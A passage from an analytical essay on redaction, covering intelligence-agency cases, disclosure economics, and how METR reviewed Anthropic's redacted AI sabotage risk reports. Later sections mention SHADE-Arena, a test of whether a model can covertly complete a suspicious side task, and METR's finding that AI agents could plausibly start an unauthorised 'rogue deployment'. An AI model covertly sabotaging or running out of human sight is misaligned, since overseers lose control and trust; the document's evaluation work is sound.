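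Some of the withheld text was favourable to the agency. Helgerson found that the programme had produced intelligence that helped identify and capture terrorists. He could not establish whether the harsh techniques had yielded anything that ordinary questioning would have missed, and he found no evidence that the plots the prisoners revealed were imminent. Both sides of the public argument over torture would have wanted to know this in 2004.

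The CIA did have secrets to protect. The 2009 release still omitted the locations of the prisons, the names of most officers, and many entire pages. Until April 2009, the agency could also argue that prisoners who knew the approved techniques would be better prepared to resist them. That argument did not apply to the power drill, because it had never been approved and was not supposed to be used in future interrogations.

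The Senate intelligence committee's study of the same programme was much larger, at more than 6,700 pages. The committee approved it in December 2012 and voted in April 2014 to seek the release of a summary of about 500 pages. The redacted summary came back in August. The director of national intelligence, James Clapper, pointed out that more than 85% of the text was unredacted. Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the committee, answered that the redactions hid key facts supporting the findings. Senator Carl Levin found that the CIA had blacked out information that the government had cleared for a different Senate report in 2009.

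Much of the argument that autumn was about pseudonyms. The committee had already replaced CIA officers' names with invented ones, and the CIA wanted those removed too. It feared that readers could use the dates, postings and actions attached to each invented name to identify the officers, some of whom were working under cover. The committee worried that without consistent labels, readers could not tell whether five bad decisions were made by five officers or by one, who had perhaps since been promoted.

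The CIA largely won this point. When the committee published the summary on December 9, about 7% of it was blacked out, including most officers' pseudonyms. The two outside psychologists who had designed the techniques kept their pseudonyms, and the prisons were identified by colours. Within days, journalists worked out that several of the worst episodes involved the same senior officer. Their work supports both sides, because the officer's record was important to the public, and determined readers could identify a person from the details alone.

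Besides the treatment of prisoners, the summary described how the CIA had repeatedly given inaccurate information about the programme to the White House, the Justice Department and Congress. The agency told Congress it had held fewer than 100 people, but the committee counted at least 119, of whom at least 26 did not meet the agency's own standard for detention. The CIA had also misinformed its inspector general. Some of the successes described in Helgerson's review rested on claims the committee found to be wrong, so even officials who read the unredacted review would have been misled.

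The CIA admitted serious mistakes but denied that it had systematically misled anyone, and most of the committee's Republicans disputed the findings. The committee's staff had worked from documents without interviewing the officers involved. The full study, which might help to settle some of these disagreements, is still secret. An appeals court ruled in 2016 that it belongs to Congress, so the Freedom of Information Act does not cover it. In 2017 the Trump administration began returning the agencies' copies to the Senate, but one copy remains among President Obama's official papers. Until the study is released, the public cannot check whether the summary represents it fairly.

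### The surveillance court's opinion of 2011

Judge John Bates wrote a court ruling on October 3, 2011, that was classified because it contained information about intelligence methods. In 2012, Senator Wyden was cleared to publish a sentence about it. The ruling became public on August 21, 2013.

The National Security Agency (NSA) was collecting some messages directly from the cables that carry internet traffic. The court had approved this believing that the agency received only individual messages connected with its foreign targets. In 2011 the government told the court that the equipment captured whole bundles of messages, including some between people inside the United States. Bates estimated that the NSA was acquiring up to 56,000 purely domestic communications a year. *The NSA Documents, Part II* (Wittes and Bateman, 2013) quotes the central finding that parts of the collection were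 "deficient on statutory and constitutional grounds".

In a footnote reported in Mother Jones' *Court Slams NSA for "Third Instance in Less Than Three Years"* (2013), Judge Bates also complained that this was the third time in under three years that the government had admitted to substantially misdescribing a major collection programme. The released text described one of the earlier occasions and blacked out the other. The redacted one may have concerned the bulk collection of internet metadata, since an opinion released that November described years of unauthorised collection under that programme.

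The failure was real, but domestic communications were a tiny share of the more than 250 million internet communications the NSA collected each year under Section 702. An unnamed senior official played down the ruling, according to Common Dreams (2013). The government had itself reported the problem to the court, and Bates approved revised procedures on November 30, 2011, less than two months after the ruling. Dealing with the data already in the NSA's databases took longer. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court noted in September 2012 that disclosing information from unauthorised surveillance can be a crime, and the agency decided to delete the older material.

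Several of the remaining cuts probably protected secrets, such as which companies helped the NSA and where it tapped their networks. Others are harder to understand, such as the case's name and number, which Georgetown Law's catalogue still has to list as redacted. But the government published the ruling, the estimate and the rebuke without revealing whose messages the agency was reading. It could have released those parts in 2011, before Congress renewed the law in December 2012.

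### An inquiry with two versions

The latest case most closely resembles a redacted safety review, because an investigator wrote both a full account of a failure and a public one, and judges compared the two.

In 2020 the BBC journalist Daniel De Simone was investigating a violent right-wing extremist who was also an MI5 informant. A former partner, known publicly as Beth, said the man had used his work for MI5 to terrorise her. When the BBC prepared to name him, the government asked the High Court for an injunction. In January 2022 a senior MI5 officer, Witness A, said MI5 had kept to its policy of neither confirming nor denying that the man, called X in court, was an informant.

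This was false. MI5's head of communications had told De Simone in June 2020 that X was an informant, to persuade him to leave X out of a programme. *HM Attorney General for England and Wales v BBC* (Carr, Sharp and Chamberlain, 2025) lists nine calls, four of which together lasted almost two hours. The officer had also revealed information about five other people De Simone was investigating.

Two groups of outsiders came close to finding this out. Special advocates, lawyers cleared to represent the BBC in closed hearings, asked eleven written questions about the conversations. MI5 answered that it had no notes and no policy of making them for all such calls. But its media policy required staff to record every contact with journalists. In August 2022, inspectors from the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), which oversees MI5's use of informants, found a record that appeared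 to authorise the disclosure. They concluded in a draft report in February 2023 that the disclosure had taken place. MI5 denied it, and IPCO accepted the denial in its final report in March 2024.

But De Simone had recorded one of the calls. When he told MI5 in November 2024 that the BBC would report the truth, government lawyers replied that MI5 stood by its evidence in full. Three weeks later, the lawyers went to the BBC's offices and listened to the recording.

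MI5 apologised to the court in January 2025, and the home secretary and the head of MI5 appointed a senior lawyer, Sir Jonathan Jones, to investigate. Jones wrote a closed report and an open one. In the open one, he blamed poor record-keeping and a faulty memory, and found no deliberate attempt to mislead. An MI5 director assured the court that the open report was a "fair and accurate" account of the findings, and the government relied on that assurance when it opposed giving the closed report even to the special advocates. MI5 gave way only after a judge indicated that he would probably order disclosure.

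After reading both versions, Carr and colleagues rejected the assurance. The open report had left out IPCO's investigation, including the commissioner's conclusion at one stage that MI5 had broken its own policy. It also lacked the closed version's details about what other MI5 officers had known. Without these passages, a reader would have thought that one man forgot some telephone calls and nobody had reason to doubt him, when in fact an official inspector had doubted him until MI5 persuaded the inspector otherwise.

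These omissions are hard to defend on security grounds. IPCO's existence and duties are public, and the government later disclosed its role in the affair without naming X. The real secret in the case is X's identity, which the injunction still protects. The BBC did not ask the court to lift that protection.

The closed report was not reliable either. Neither Jones nor MI5's internal investigators had asked De Simone what was said in the calls, and Jones initially reached his findings without speaking to the officer who made the calls. His instructions were to establish what happened without deciding why particular people acted as they did, which the judges found incoherent. They refused to rely on either inquiry and called for a new one under IPCO.

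That investigation, led by Sir John Goldring, reached much harsher conclusions. According to IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation* (2026), the officer had known all along what he had done, others at MI5 had known too, and a false account was allowed to take hold. Irwin Mitchell's *MI5, Agent X and False Evidence to the Courts* (2026) reports that Goldring found one senior officer had repeatedly told "lies". Goldring also found that the officer never had proper authorisation, which corrects the High Court's 2025 account. The prime minister and the courts received the closed version of his report on July 6, 2026, and the public received an open one ten days later.

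The home secretary promised closer oversight of MI5 (Lawless, 2026, *UK intelligence watchdog raps MI5 for lying to courts*). On November 3, 2026, the High Court decided that contempt proceedings against MI5 or any of its officers would not be in the public interest, although the police may still pass evidence of a crime to prosecutors (The Straits Times, 2026, *UK spy agency MI5 will not face contempt case for misleading evidence*). Green (2026), in *Spies and judges*, calls the decision depressing and doubts that any prosecution will follow, but accepts that a court cannot simply adopt another investigator's findings, particularly when they are disputed, as they are here.

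### Needless cuts and an accusation that failed

Some redactions hide nothing of importance. In April 2018 the Republican majority on the House intelligence committee published its report on Russian interference in the 2016 election, after the intelligence agencies had redacted it. Mike Conaway, the congressman who led the inquiry, complained that many of the redactions covered information that was already public, such as witnesses' names and previously declassified facts.

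A week later the committee released a version with fewer cuts. The restored passages included testimony that the FBI agents who interviewed Michael Flynn, President Trump's first national security adviser, had seen no physical signs that he was lying. Flynn had pleaded guilty to lying to them. Some Republicans thought officials had hidden the testimony because it was awkward for the FBI. But the court had not yet sentenced Flynn, so officials also had an ordinary reason to be careful with evidence about him. They more likely cut the names and the declassified facts out of habit than to conceal them. An official who checks hundreds of pages against a list of sensitive subjects may not know what others have already released.

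The surveillance court's opinion later had the same problem. In 2017 the government released related documents but withheld dates and wording that were already public in the 2013 release, as emptywheel's *The reclassification of details on the 2011 upstream fight* (2017) found by comparing them. Such cuts cannot protect a secret, and they can't hide a failure from anyone who has the earlier document. They mainly waste readers' time and make the justified cuts beside them look suspicious.

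In Denmark, secrecy left the public unable to judge an accusation against an intelligence agency. On August 24, 2020, the Danish Intelligence Oversight Board issued a short statement about the country's foreign and military intelligence service, based on material from one or more whistleblowers. The board accused the service of withholding crucial information and giving it false information, and suggested that the service might have collected data about Danes unlawfully. The supporting analysis filled several volumes, all classified. The government sent the head of the service and several other officials home.

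A commission of judges then examined the accusations. In December 2021, almost 16 months after the board's statement, the commission announced that it had found no basis for criticising the service or the officials on these points. Its full report is classified too. The board may have misread the documents, or the commission may have taken a more generous view of the law, but the public can't tell which because it has only their conclusions.

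In the Danish case, the withheld material apparently included facts in the officials' favour, which they could not use to defend themselves in public. A withheld text may therefore be no more damning than the public one. A reviewer who publishes an accusation without its evidence can be unfair to the accused in a way that only a fuller release would correct.

### Which failures stayed hidden, and how they came out

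| Case | Failure in the withheld text | How it came out | Delay | Still secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reynolds | Missing heat shields on a bomber | Declassification and a daughter's search | 47 years after the ruling | Nothing significant |
| Mohamed | MI5's knowledge of mistreatment | Court order | 18 months | The original American reports |
| Arar | CSIS's suspicions and an incomplete warrant request | Court order | 11 months | Some disputed passages |
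| Surveillance court | Unlawful collection and misstatements to judges | Lawsuit, after Snowden's leaks | 23 months | Companies, technical details and one misstatement |
| CIA inspector general | Unapproved threats and harsher waterboarding | Lawsuit and a new president | 15 months after the first release | Prison locations and many names |
| Senate summary | Inaccurate claims to the rest of government | Committee vote and negotiation | Two years | Most pseudonyms and the full study |
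| MI5 | A watchdog's finding that MI5 had contested | A journalist's recording and a judge | Ten weeks after the open report | X's identity |

The withheld text in this group usually showed that officials had known something they denied or had misinformed the people meant to supervise them. Physical carelessness, as in the bomber crash, was the exception. MI5 misinformed a parliamentary committee, two courts and an inspector. The CIA misinformed its own inspector general, and the court overseeing the NSA listed three misdescribed programmes. Hiding this kind of failure is particularly damaging because the public accepts secrecy on the understanding that somebody with access is being told the truth.

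The stated reasons for secrecy were usually real. Some of these documents involved informants, secret prisons, an ally's confidence or the location of cable taps. But in every case the eventual release exposed the failure while most of those secrets stayed protected, so the original redactions had removed more than necessary. The pseudonyms are the hardest exception, because they let readers follow an officer's record but might also identify the officer.

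The number of words withheld was a poor guide to their importance. Seven withheld sub-paragraphs changed what the public knew about MI5, and 1,500 withheld words changed who seemed to be at fault in the Arar affair. Readers could see that text was missing from both documents, but the open report on MI5 gave no sign that the watchdog's investigation had been left out, so its readers had no reason to ask for it.

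Agencies rarely volunteered the correction. The main exception is the NSA's report to its court, and even that was kept from the public for two years. Usually the correction came about because someone outside the agency had independent evidence, such as De Simone's recording, or because a judge read the disputed passage instead of accepting a description of it. In Reynolds, the Supreme Court upheld the secrecy of a report it had not read, and the families waited until 2000 to see it. In Arar, a judge read the passages one by one and within a year separated the harmful ones from the merely awkward.

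These cases can't show how often redactions hide failures, because they became known mostly after somebody suspected wrongdoing and fought for the text. People rarely sue over a redaction that protected an informant's name, and newspapers rarely report it when the name is released. Bad redactions are therefore overrepresented in the sample. The sample also omits an unknown number of failures that are still secret. Almost all the cases come from countries where judges can order disclosure and newspapers can report it, so they are weak evidence about countries where neither is true.

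## Why a valid reason for secrecy can cover bad results

Since the early 1980s, economists have studied what a buyer should conclude when a seller knows a product's quality but doesn't disclose it. The answer depends mostly on whether the seller could have a valid reason for staying silent. A developer that knows what its safety review found is in roughly the seller's position, and the public is in the buyer's.

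### When nothing excuses silence

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) considers a seller of boxes that hold between 0 and 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may leave a box unlabelled but may not lie. A buyer who sees no label should assume the box is empty, because a seller with three apples could have written "at least three" and charged more. By the same reasoning, a buyer who reads "at least six" should assume the box holds exactly six. Sellers who understand how buyers think gain nothing by being vague, so they print the true number.

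Economists call this process unravelling. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* illustrates it with students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. If only students with at least 3.8 reveal their grades, outsiders will expect the rest to average 2.9. Students between 2.9 and 3.8 then do better by revealing theirs, which lowers the expected average for the remainder to 2.45. This continues until only the worst students have nothing to gain by revealing their grades.

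Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can conceal data about a product but cannot misreport it. The salesman can always show the buyer everything, so he will never choose a report that leaves the buyer with a lower opinion than the full data would. The buyer's estimates are therefore never too low. Because a rational buyer's estimates are also right on average, they can never be too high either, so the buyer reaches the same estimate as they would with the full data, even when the salesman conceals some of it.

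If this held for AI, developers would publish nearly all their results without a law requiring it, because readers would treat a missing result as a terrible one. But the argument only works for claims that someone can check. Grossman contrasts a diamond's weight with a promise that a product will "make the buyer happy", and "our safeguards are strong" is closer to the promise. Milgrom points out that buyers must also be able to tell that a seller is holding something back. Readers of the first open report on MI5's false evidence could not tell that anything had been withheld.

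Publication must also cost nothing. Smith considers a publication cost c, which could arise because competitors learn a trade secret. If results are spread evenly from 0 to 1, developers stay silent about results below 2c, so a cost of 0.1 keeps the worst fifth unpublished. A sensible reader then knows that every silent developer has a poor result.

### Hiding among developers with a good excuse

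Unravelling fails when some sellers have an innocent reason to say nothing. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, and Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, studied company managers who might have no news. Investors cannot tell those managers from ones with bad news, so managers with bad news can stay silent without being identified. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) reviews this work and explains that the problem arises because senders, here the managers, cannot prove that they lack evidence.

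This example adapts their model to safety reviews. In the original, innocent managers have no information. Here every developer has a result, but some have a valid reason not to publish it, for example because it contains details that would enable misuse. Results range from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and all are equally likely. A share p of developers cannot publish, and for now, whether they can publish is unrelated to their results. The others publish only if doing so makes them look better than staying silent.

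Those others will publish above some threshold T and stay silent below it. Two groups are then silent. The developers with a valid reason make up a share p of the total, and their results average 1/2. The ones who are hiding make up a share (1 − p)T, and their results average T/2. The average result behind a silence is therefore

[p × 1/2 + (1 − p)T × T/2] ÷ [p + (1 − p)T].

A developer whose result is exactly T must do equally well by publishing it or by staying silent, so this average must equal T. Multiplying out gives

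(1 − p)T² + 2pT − p = 0,

and the positive solution is T = (√p − p)/(1 − p), which simplifies to √p/(1 + √p).

The share of developers who stay silent, p + (1 − p)T, equals √p. Since a share p of all developers are silent for a valid reason, they make up p/√p = √p of the silent developers.

| Developers with a valid reason | Threshold | Developers who are silent | Silences that hide a bad result | Developers hiding a bad result |
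|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1/11 | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| 4% | 1/6 | 20% | 80% | 16% |
| 25% | 1/3 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 64% | 4/9 | 80% | 20% | 16% |

If a quarter of developers have a valid reason for secrecy, half of all developers stay silent, and half of those are hiding bad results. If only 4% have a valid reason, a fifth stay silent, but 80% of those are hiding bad results. Any one silence is therefore more suspicious when valid reasons are rare. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026) has a more general version of this result, in which silence is stronger evidence of concealment when the sender is more likely to have information.

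Tightening the grounds for secrecy so that 4% of developers have a valid reason, rather than 25%, removes 84% of the valid excuses but only about a third of the hiding. Hiding also lowers the ratings of developers who have a valid reason to stay silent. In the 25% case, a reader should rate every silent developer at 1/3, although those with a valid reason average 1/2.

US company filings offer some evidence that companies use redactions both to protect commercial secrets and to hide bad news. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) lets companies cut passages from important contracts if publication would harm them competitively and the passages are immaterial to investors. *Do Firms Redact Information from Material Contracts to Conceal Bad News?*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by the accounting professors Dichu Bao, Yongtae Kim and Lixin Su, describes an attempt to separate these motives.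 The professors used investors' bets against a company's shares, adjusted for other influences, as a sign of bad news that its managers probably knew. Companies asked for more redactions after such bets rose. Redactions requested when the bets were high tended to precede poor results, while those requested when the bets were low tended to precede good ones.

The measure is indirect, since nobody read the missing passages. But it fits the model well, because both kinds of company invoked the same rule, and an investor reading the redacted contract could not have told them apart.

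### A reader who can vouch for a silence

Suppose that someone the public trusts reads the full version and can certify, without revealing any secrets, that a developer has a valid reason for its silence. Developers with a valid reason will want the certificate, because it raises their rating from 1/3 to 1/2 in the 25% case. The public can then infer that a developer who stays silent without a certificate has no valid reason. Grossman's reasoning applies to these remaining developers, so the threshold falls to zero and they publish.

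Certificates help even if some developers who deserve them don't get them. If 80% of deserving developers are certified, the threshold falls from 1/3 to 1/5, and the share of all developers hiding a bad result falls from 25% to 15%. Three quarters of the developers that stay silent without a certificate are then hiding a bad result, so a developer that deserves a certificate has a strong reason to get one.

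The certifier has to read the passage itself, not a description of it. An inspector who relies on the organisation's account can be talked out of a correct finding, as happened with MI5. The developer must also be unable to suppress the certifier's answer without anyone noticing. In *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023), a third party who certifies that the sender is withholding nothing has the same effect as mandatory disclosure. If the sender can stop the third party from reporting, it can again pretend it learned nothing. A developer that can leave a review without anyone knowing has much the same option.

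Until 2019, companies had to send the SEC the full contract and get approval before redacting it. Since then, they have been able to redact without asking. According to SMU Cox's *Redacted* (2023), redactions became 23% more frequent after the change. In *Do Companies Redact Material Information From Confidential SEC Filings?* (2022), Anne Thompson, Oktay Urcan and Hayoung Yoon also found that trading by company insiders after redacted filings became more pronounced, which suggests that some of the missing text mattered to investors. The speed at which share prices absorbed information did not change significantly.

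Two dissertations have since revisited the change. Han (2026), in *The Unintended Consequences of Deregulating Confidential Treatments*, found that redaction became less closely tied to competition and more so to needlessly complex reporting, as one would expect if more companies were using the rule as cover. Alferov (2026), in *The Impact of Change in the Legal Definition of Confidentiality*, found that the increases in redaction and insider trading shrink over a longer period. Some of the additional redactions may also be legitimate, because dropping the application made those easier too. The evidence modestly supports the idea that a certifying reader deters abuse, but it doesn't support the model's prediction that hiding stops entirely.

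### When the worst result holds the most dangerous detail

In AI, whether there is a valid reason for secrecy often depends on the result, although the example assumed the two were unrelated. A model that works out a new route to a weapon produces both a terrible result and a transcript that nobody should publish, whereas transcripts of useless answers about pathogens are harmless. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) allows for such a link in its model of sellers and tests.

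Suppose the chance of a valid reason falls steadily from 50% for the worst result to zero for the best, so that it still averages 25%. The threshold T now satisfies (1 + T)³ = 2, so it is about 0.26, and about 15% of developers hide a bad result instead of 25%. Fewer hide because readers now infer a worse result from silence. A certifying reader could again reduce that figure to zero.

But the certificate is no longer reassuring. Almost half of the worst tenth of results would stay secret for a valid reason, which the certifier would correctly confirm. The public would know that those developers were honest, but not which models were the most dangerous.

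The remedy is to separate the conclusion from its evidence. If a review can publish the score or the level of risk without the transcript, the valid reason for secrecy applies only to the transcript, and a developer has no excuse for withholding the score. The public may well learn more from a vague conclusion from every developer than from detailed evidence from only those with good results. *Certification Design with Common Values* contains a similar result for sellers of goods, in which a regulator who wants transparency prefers a less precise signal because more sellers then get certified and disclose.

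The certifying reader would also have to check the conclusion against the withheld evidence. Otherwise, a developer could publish a rating of "moderate risk" when the withheld transcript supports "high". Publishing the conclusion while withholding the evidence does not work in the rare case where the conclusion is itself a dangerous discovery.

### Credulous readers and candid developers

The models also assume that readers are suspicious enough when information is withheld. Consumer Law & Policy Blog's *Study suggests consumers assume product quality may be higher than it is* reports on a laboratory experiment by Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin in which one player decided whether to reveal a number to another. Senders disclosed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones, and receivers were not sceptical enough when they were told nothing.

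If readers treat silence as a sign of an average result, every developer that is free to choose and has a result below 1/2 will stay silent. In the 25% case, the share of developers hiding a bad result rises from 25% to 37.5%. A certifying reader would not help much either, because readers who treat silence this way would not notice a missing certificate unless someone told them.

The models are too pessimistic in another respect. Smith notes that managers often disclose bad news, perhaps to build a reputation for candour or to avoid lawsuits, whereas the model assumes they care only about today's share price. Anthropic's disclosure of its own eleven-month lapse is hard to explain without such motives. But a reputation for candour is worth having only if outsiders sometimes discover what a developer left out. Jung and Kwon describe one way outsiders can find out. When bad news gets out independently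 and managers respond with information showing that things are less bad than people feared, they reveal that they had been withholding that information.

### Choosing the tests and the reviewer

A developer can also influence what the public sees without redacting anything. Milgrom showed that when a buyer can take in only a few of a salesman's many pieces of data, the salesman will present the most favourable ones. Suppose a developer runs 20 tests whose results are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and reports the best five. Those five will average about 0.86, although the full set averages 0.5. Readers can work out that the other 15 probably average about 0.38 only if they know there were 20 tests. The number and subjects of the unpublished tests can therefore matter more than further detail about the published ones.

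DeMarzo and colleagues studied sellers who privately choose a test and reveal which one they took only if they publish the result. Such sellers prefer accurate tests that seldom fail to give an answer, but they also tend towards simple pass-or-fail tests that are too easy to pass. DeMarzo and colleagues conclude that a regulator could make the market better informed by imposing a higher standard. A developer that reports only whether its model crossed a danger threshold should therefore not set that threshold. A shallow test can still have an innocent explanation, because finer evidence is more expensive, as *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure* (2022) assumes.

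The choice of reviewer works in a similar way. Bond issuers have been able to request preliminary credit ratings and use only the favourable ones, without investors learning of the rest. Suppose a model has a serious flaw that any competent outside evaluator has a 70% chance of finding. A developer that hires one evaluator has a 30% chance of a clean report. If it quietly hires three who work independently, the chance that at least one misses the flaw is about 66%, and the developer can publish that evaluator's report unedited.

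Paid reviewers may also compete to be lenient. DeMarzo and colleagues discuss an earlier model by Alessandro Lizzeri in which a certifier with no competitors earns the most by selling a test that gives the market no information. In their own model, some information gets through. Neither model covers an evaluator that cares about safety or its reputation, as many AI evaluators presumably do. But an evaluator's goodwill does not help against a developer that hires several evaluators and drops the critical ones. Publicly naming each evaluator before the work begins would make this much harder without giving attackers anything they could use.

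## Who controls the text of an outside evaluation

Before a developer opens its files to an outside evaluator, the two usually agree on who controls what the evaluator publishes. The agreement may let the developer stop publication, remove passages, or only comment on a draft. It also determines whether the evaluator may tell readers that something is missing. The best-documented arrangements are between METR and Anthropic. In 2025, METR judged the cuts Anthropic made to its own report. By November 2026, METR was writing its own reports from Anthropic's internal data, and Anthropic was cutting text from them.

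### Four questions about a cut

In 2025 Anthropic wrote a pilot report on whether its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might commit sabotage, meaning that they would act on their own in ways that contributed significantly to a later catastrophe. It gave METR the full version and the planned public version, and asked for a public opinion on the redactions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) answers four questions about them:

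1. Scope: what kind of material did Anthropic cut, and how much of it?
2. Justification: does METR agree with the reasons Anthropic gave publicly?
3. Balance: do the cuts weigh Anthropic's legitimate interests reasonably against society's interest in transparency?
4. Materiality: does any cut bear on a point where METR disagrees with the report?

The cuts were fairly small and covered how Anthropic filters training data, how it trains its models, how one generation differs from the next, and the state of its internal research. Anthropic gave two general reasons, preventing misuse and protecting commercially sensitive information, and METR accepted both. METR also confirmed that Anthropic had marked every cut where it occurred.

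The fourth question excludes secret passages that persuaded METR to agree with Anthropic, and the pilot report had some. Anthropic needed to show that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, and that Opus 4.1 was close enough to Opus 4 for the same argument to cover it. Part of its evidence was an estimate of effective compute, the amount of computation a model's performance would have required if algorithms had stayed the same. METR considered the secret passages the only cuts material to its assessment and recommended that Anthropic summarise them. The public version then disclosed that METR had received the estimate. Readers learned what kind of evidence existed but not the number, so they had to trust METR that it supported the conclusion.

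The review also led Anthropic to improve its report before publication. An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, while the published one lists 9 and 3, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of the problems. METR gave the earlier count in a footnote, so readers who check it can tell that METR found the first version of the report less convincing.

### The five cuts in the Opus 4.6 report

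In March 2026 METR asked the same questions about Anthropic's next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* counts five redactions, each with a footnote giving the reason. Anthropic said four protected intellectual property and one was made for "public safety reasons".

METR found the first label broadly appropriate, although one of the four passages contained no intellectual property and was only commercially sensitive. It would have labelled the fifth cut "public safety and operational security reasons". Operational security means protecting the company's own defences, which is a different reason from keeping weapons knowledge out of a report. It may also protect the public, since an intruder who gets past those defences could steal a model.

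On balance, METR thought that publishing any of the five redacted passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk. The exception was some information in one passage, which Anthropic could have released with little downside. The redacted text had not greatly influenced METR's conclusions, and METR agreed with Anthropic that the overall risk was very low but not negligible.

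Anthropic had also answered more than two dozen questions privately, and METR did not examine whether those answers belonged in the report. Some would have interested readers. For example, the report used SHADE-Arena, a test of whether a model can carry out a suspicious side task during ordinary work without attracting attention. Anthropic told METR that its experiments with this test had methodological problems and that the model was probably worse at it than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the score but slightly more inclined to suspect that other experiments had undetected problems. METR published Anthropic's answer in its review.

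Anthropic had never put that fact in the report, so a reviewer who checks only the marked redactions would miss it. Readers found out because METR was writing its own text and could include what it had learned.

METR was also able to publish a judgment without disclosing the confidential information behind it. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 was similar enough to Opus 4.5 for the older model's good behaviour to be reassuring. After seeing private information about the changes in scale and training, METR replied that the differences were plausibly too large for that behaviour to offer much reassurance.

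A report can have no redactions and still give too little evidence for its conclusion. In spring 2026, METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, there were no specific redactions to assess, but the published evidence was inadequate. Anthropic relied on a small survey of its employees and counted one missing answer as a "no" when summarising the results. Based on the report alone, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low. It accepted that conclusion because it had other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

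### The Frontier Risk Report

METR had more control over the text of its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, which covered AI agents inside four companies. Each company let METR use its most capable internal model, with the model's unedited intermediate reasoning, and supplied information about how its staff used and monitored AI agents. METR then wrote a private report for each company. It also wrote the public report, but the companies approved which of their non-public facts it could disclose.

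None of the four companies had a right to approve the public report. They received a draft as notice a week before publication, and METR made small corrections in response to their comments. Under some earlier arrangements, companies could review and approve METR's reports. The change mattered because the conclusion was uncomfortable. METR found that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, though not one that would survive serious efforts to stop it.

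Each company could still redact or anonymise non-public information about itself. METR did not mark each gap, but stated in a redaction summary at the top of the report that no company had cut anything important to the conclusions except where noted. Unlike with the asterisks in British intelligence reports, readers learn whether the missing text matters, but not where most of the gaps are.

An evaluator can "qualify" such a statement, much as a financial auditor qualifies an opinion, to warn readers that something important is missing. METR did so only for redactions it considered highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgment it admitted was subjective. The companies removed some interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and METR neither qualified the statement nor mentioned the cuts elsewhere. The statement also covers only what METR saw, which excludes any document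 a company never handed over.

The agreements also let a company leave for any reason, without the public learning that it had taken part, at any time before it approved the use of its information. Suppose six companies join such an assessment and two leave after reading private reports that describe their monitoring as weak. The public report would then cover only the four companies with better monitoring. Every sentence in it could be true, including the redaction summary statement, and readers would still get too favourable a picture of the industry. METR's report names four participants, and under its terms readers would not know if a fifth had dropped out.

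METR offered silent exit to persuade companies to join a process that nobody had tried before. It acknowledged that, to keep good relations with them, it set a relatively high bar for contesting a redaction, avoided inviting striking comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant to the main assessment.

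A careful editor might drop a claim of that last kind anyway. Avoiding comparisons is harder to defend, since a citizen or legislator would want to know if one company monitored its agents much worse than the others. Redaction summary statements don't cover this kind of restraint, because the company doesn't cut anything. Readers know about it only because METR disclosed it in a footnote.

A commenter on the report's Substack page concluded that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company does. METR's main weakness is perhaps its dependence on companies for access to unreleased models, rather than a lack of money. METR's *Updates* records commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, but donors cannot provide that access.

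### The promises of autumn 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was "unilaterally committing" to host embedded evaluators. According to Charnock and colleagues, he promised the evaluators ongoing access, desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Sam Altman of OpenAI then also promised employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support without committing as far.

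These promises mostly concerned what evaluators could see. The AI Evaluator Forum, which has set minimum conditions for credible embedded assessments, also wanted evaluators to keep full editorial control over what they wrote. It wanted them to disclose and manage conflicts of interest, and to avoid significant commercial ties to the developer or payments that depend on the result.

Anthropic announced its first arrangement on October 15. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". Evaluators would see this material and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions about the risks. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and was talking to Hugging Face and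 others.

Press accounts emphasised different parts of the arrangement. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reported that six METR staff could publish their conclusions without a company veto. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) stressed that Anthropic could still require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Both were right, and METR's publications over the next three weeks showed how much a veto and a right to redact can differ in practice.

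The first, on October 20, was a short review that METR had agreed to before the new arrangement. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the internal version of Anthropic's August report. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed some wording and points of method during the publication process but none of their conclusions. The veto could still have influenced them before they submitted a draft, but they disclosed it, so readers could allow for it.

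The second publication, on November 5, came from the deeper access that Anthropic had promised.

| METR publication in 2026 | Could a company block it? | What could a company remove? | What METR told readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, May | No, but it could withdraw silently before approving its information | Non-public information about itself | No important cuts beyond those noted |
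| Review of the misalignment section, October 20 | Yes | Any part | No cuts |
| Assessment of research acceleration, November 5 | Not the conclusions | Any non-public information | Anthropic cut most of the most informative evidence |

### What Anthropic cut in November

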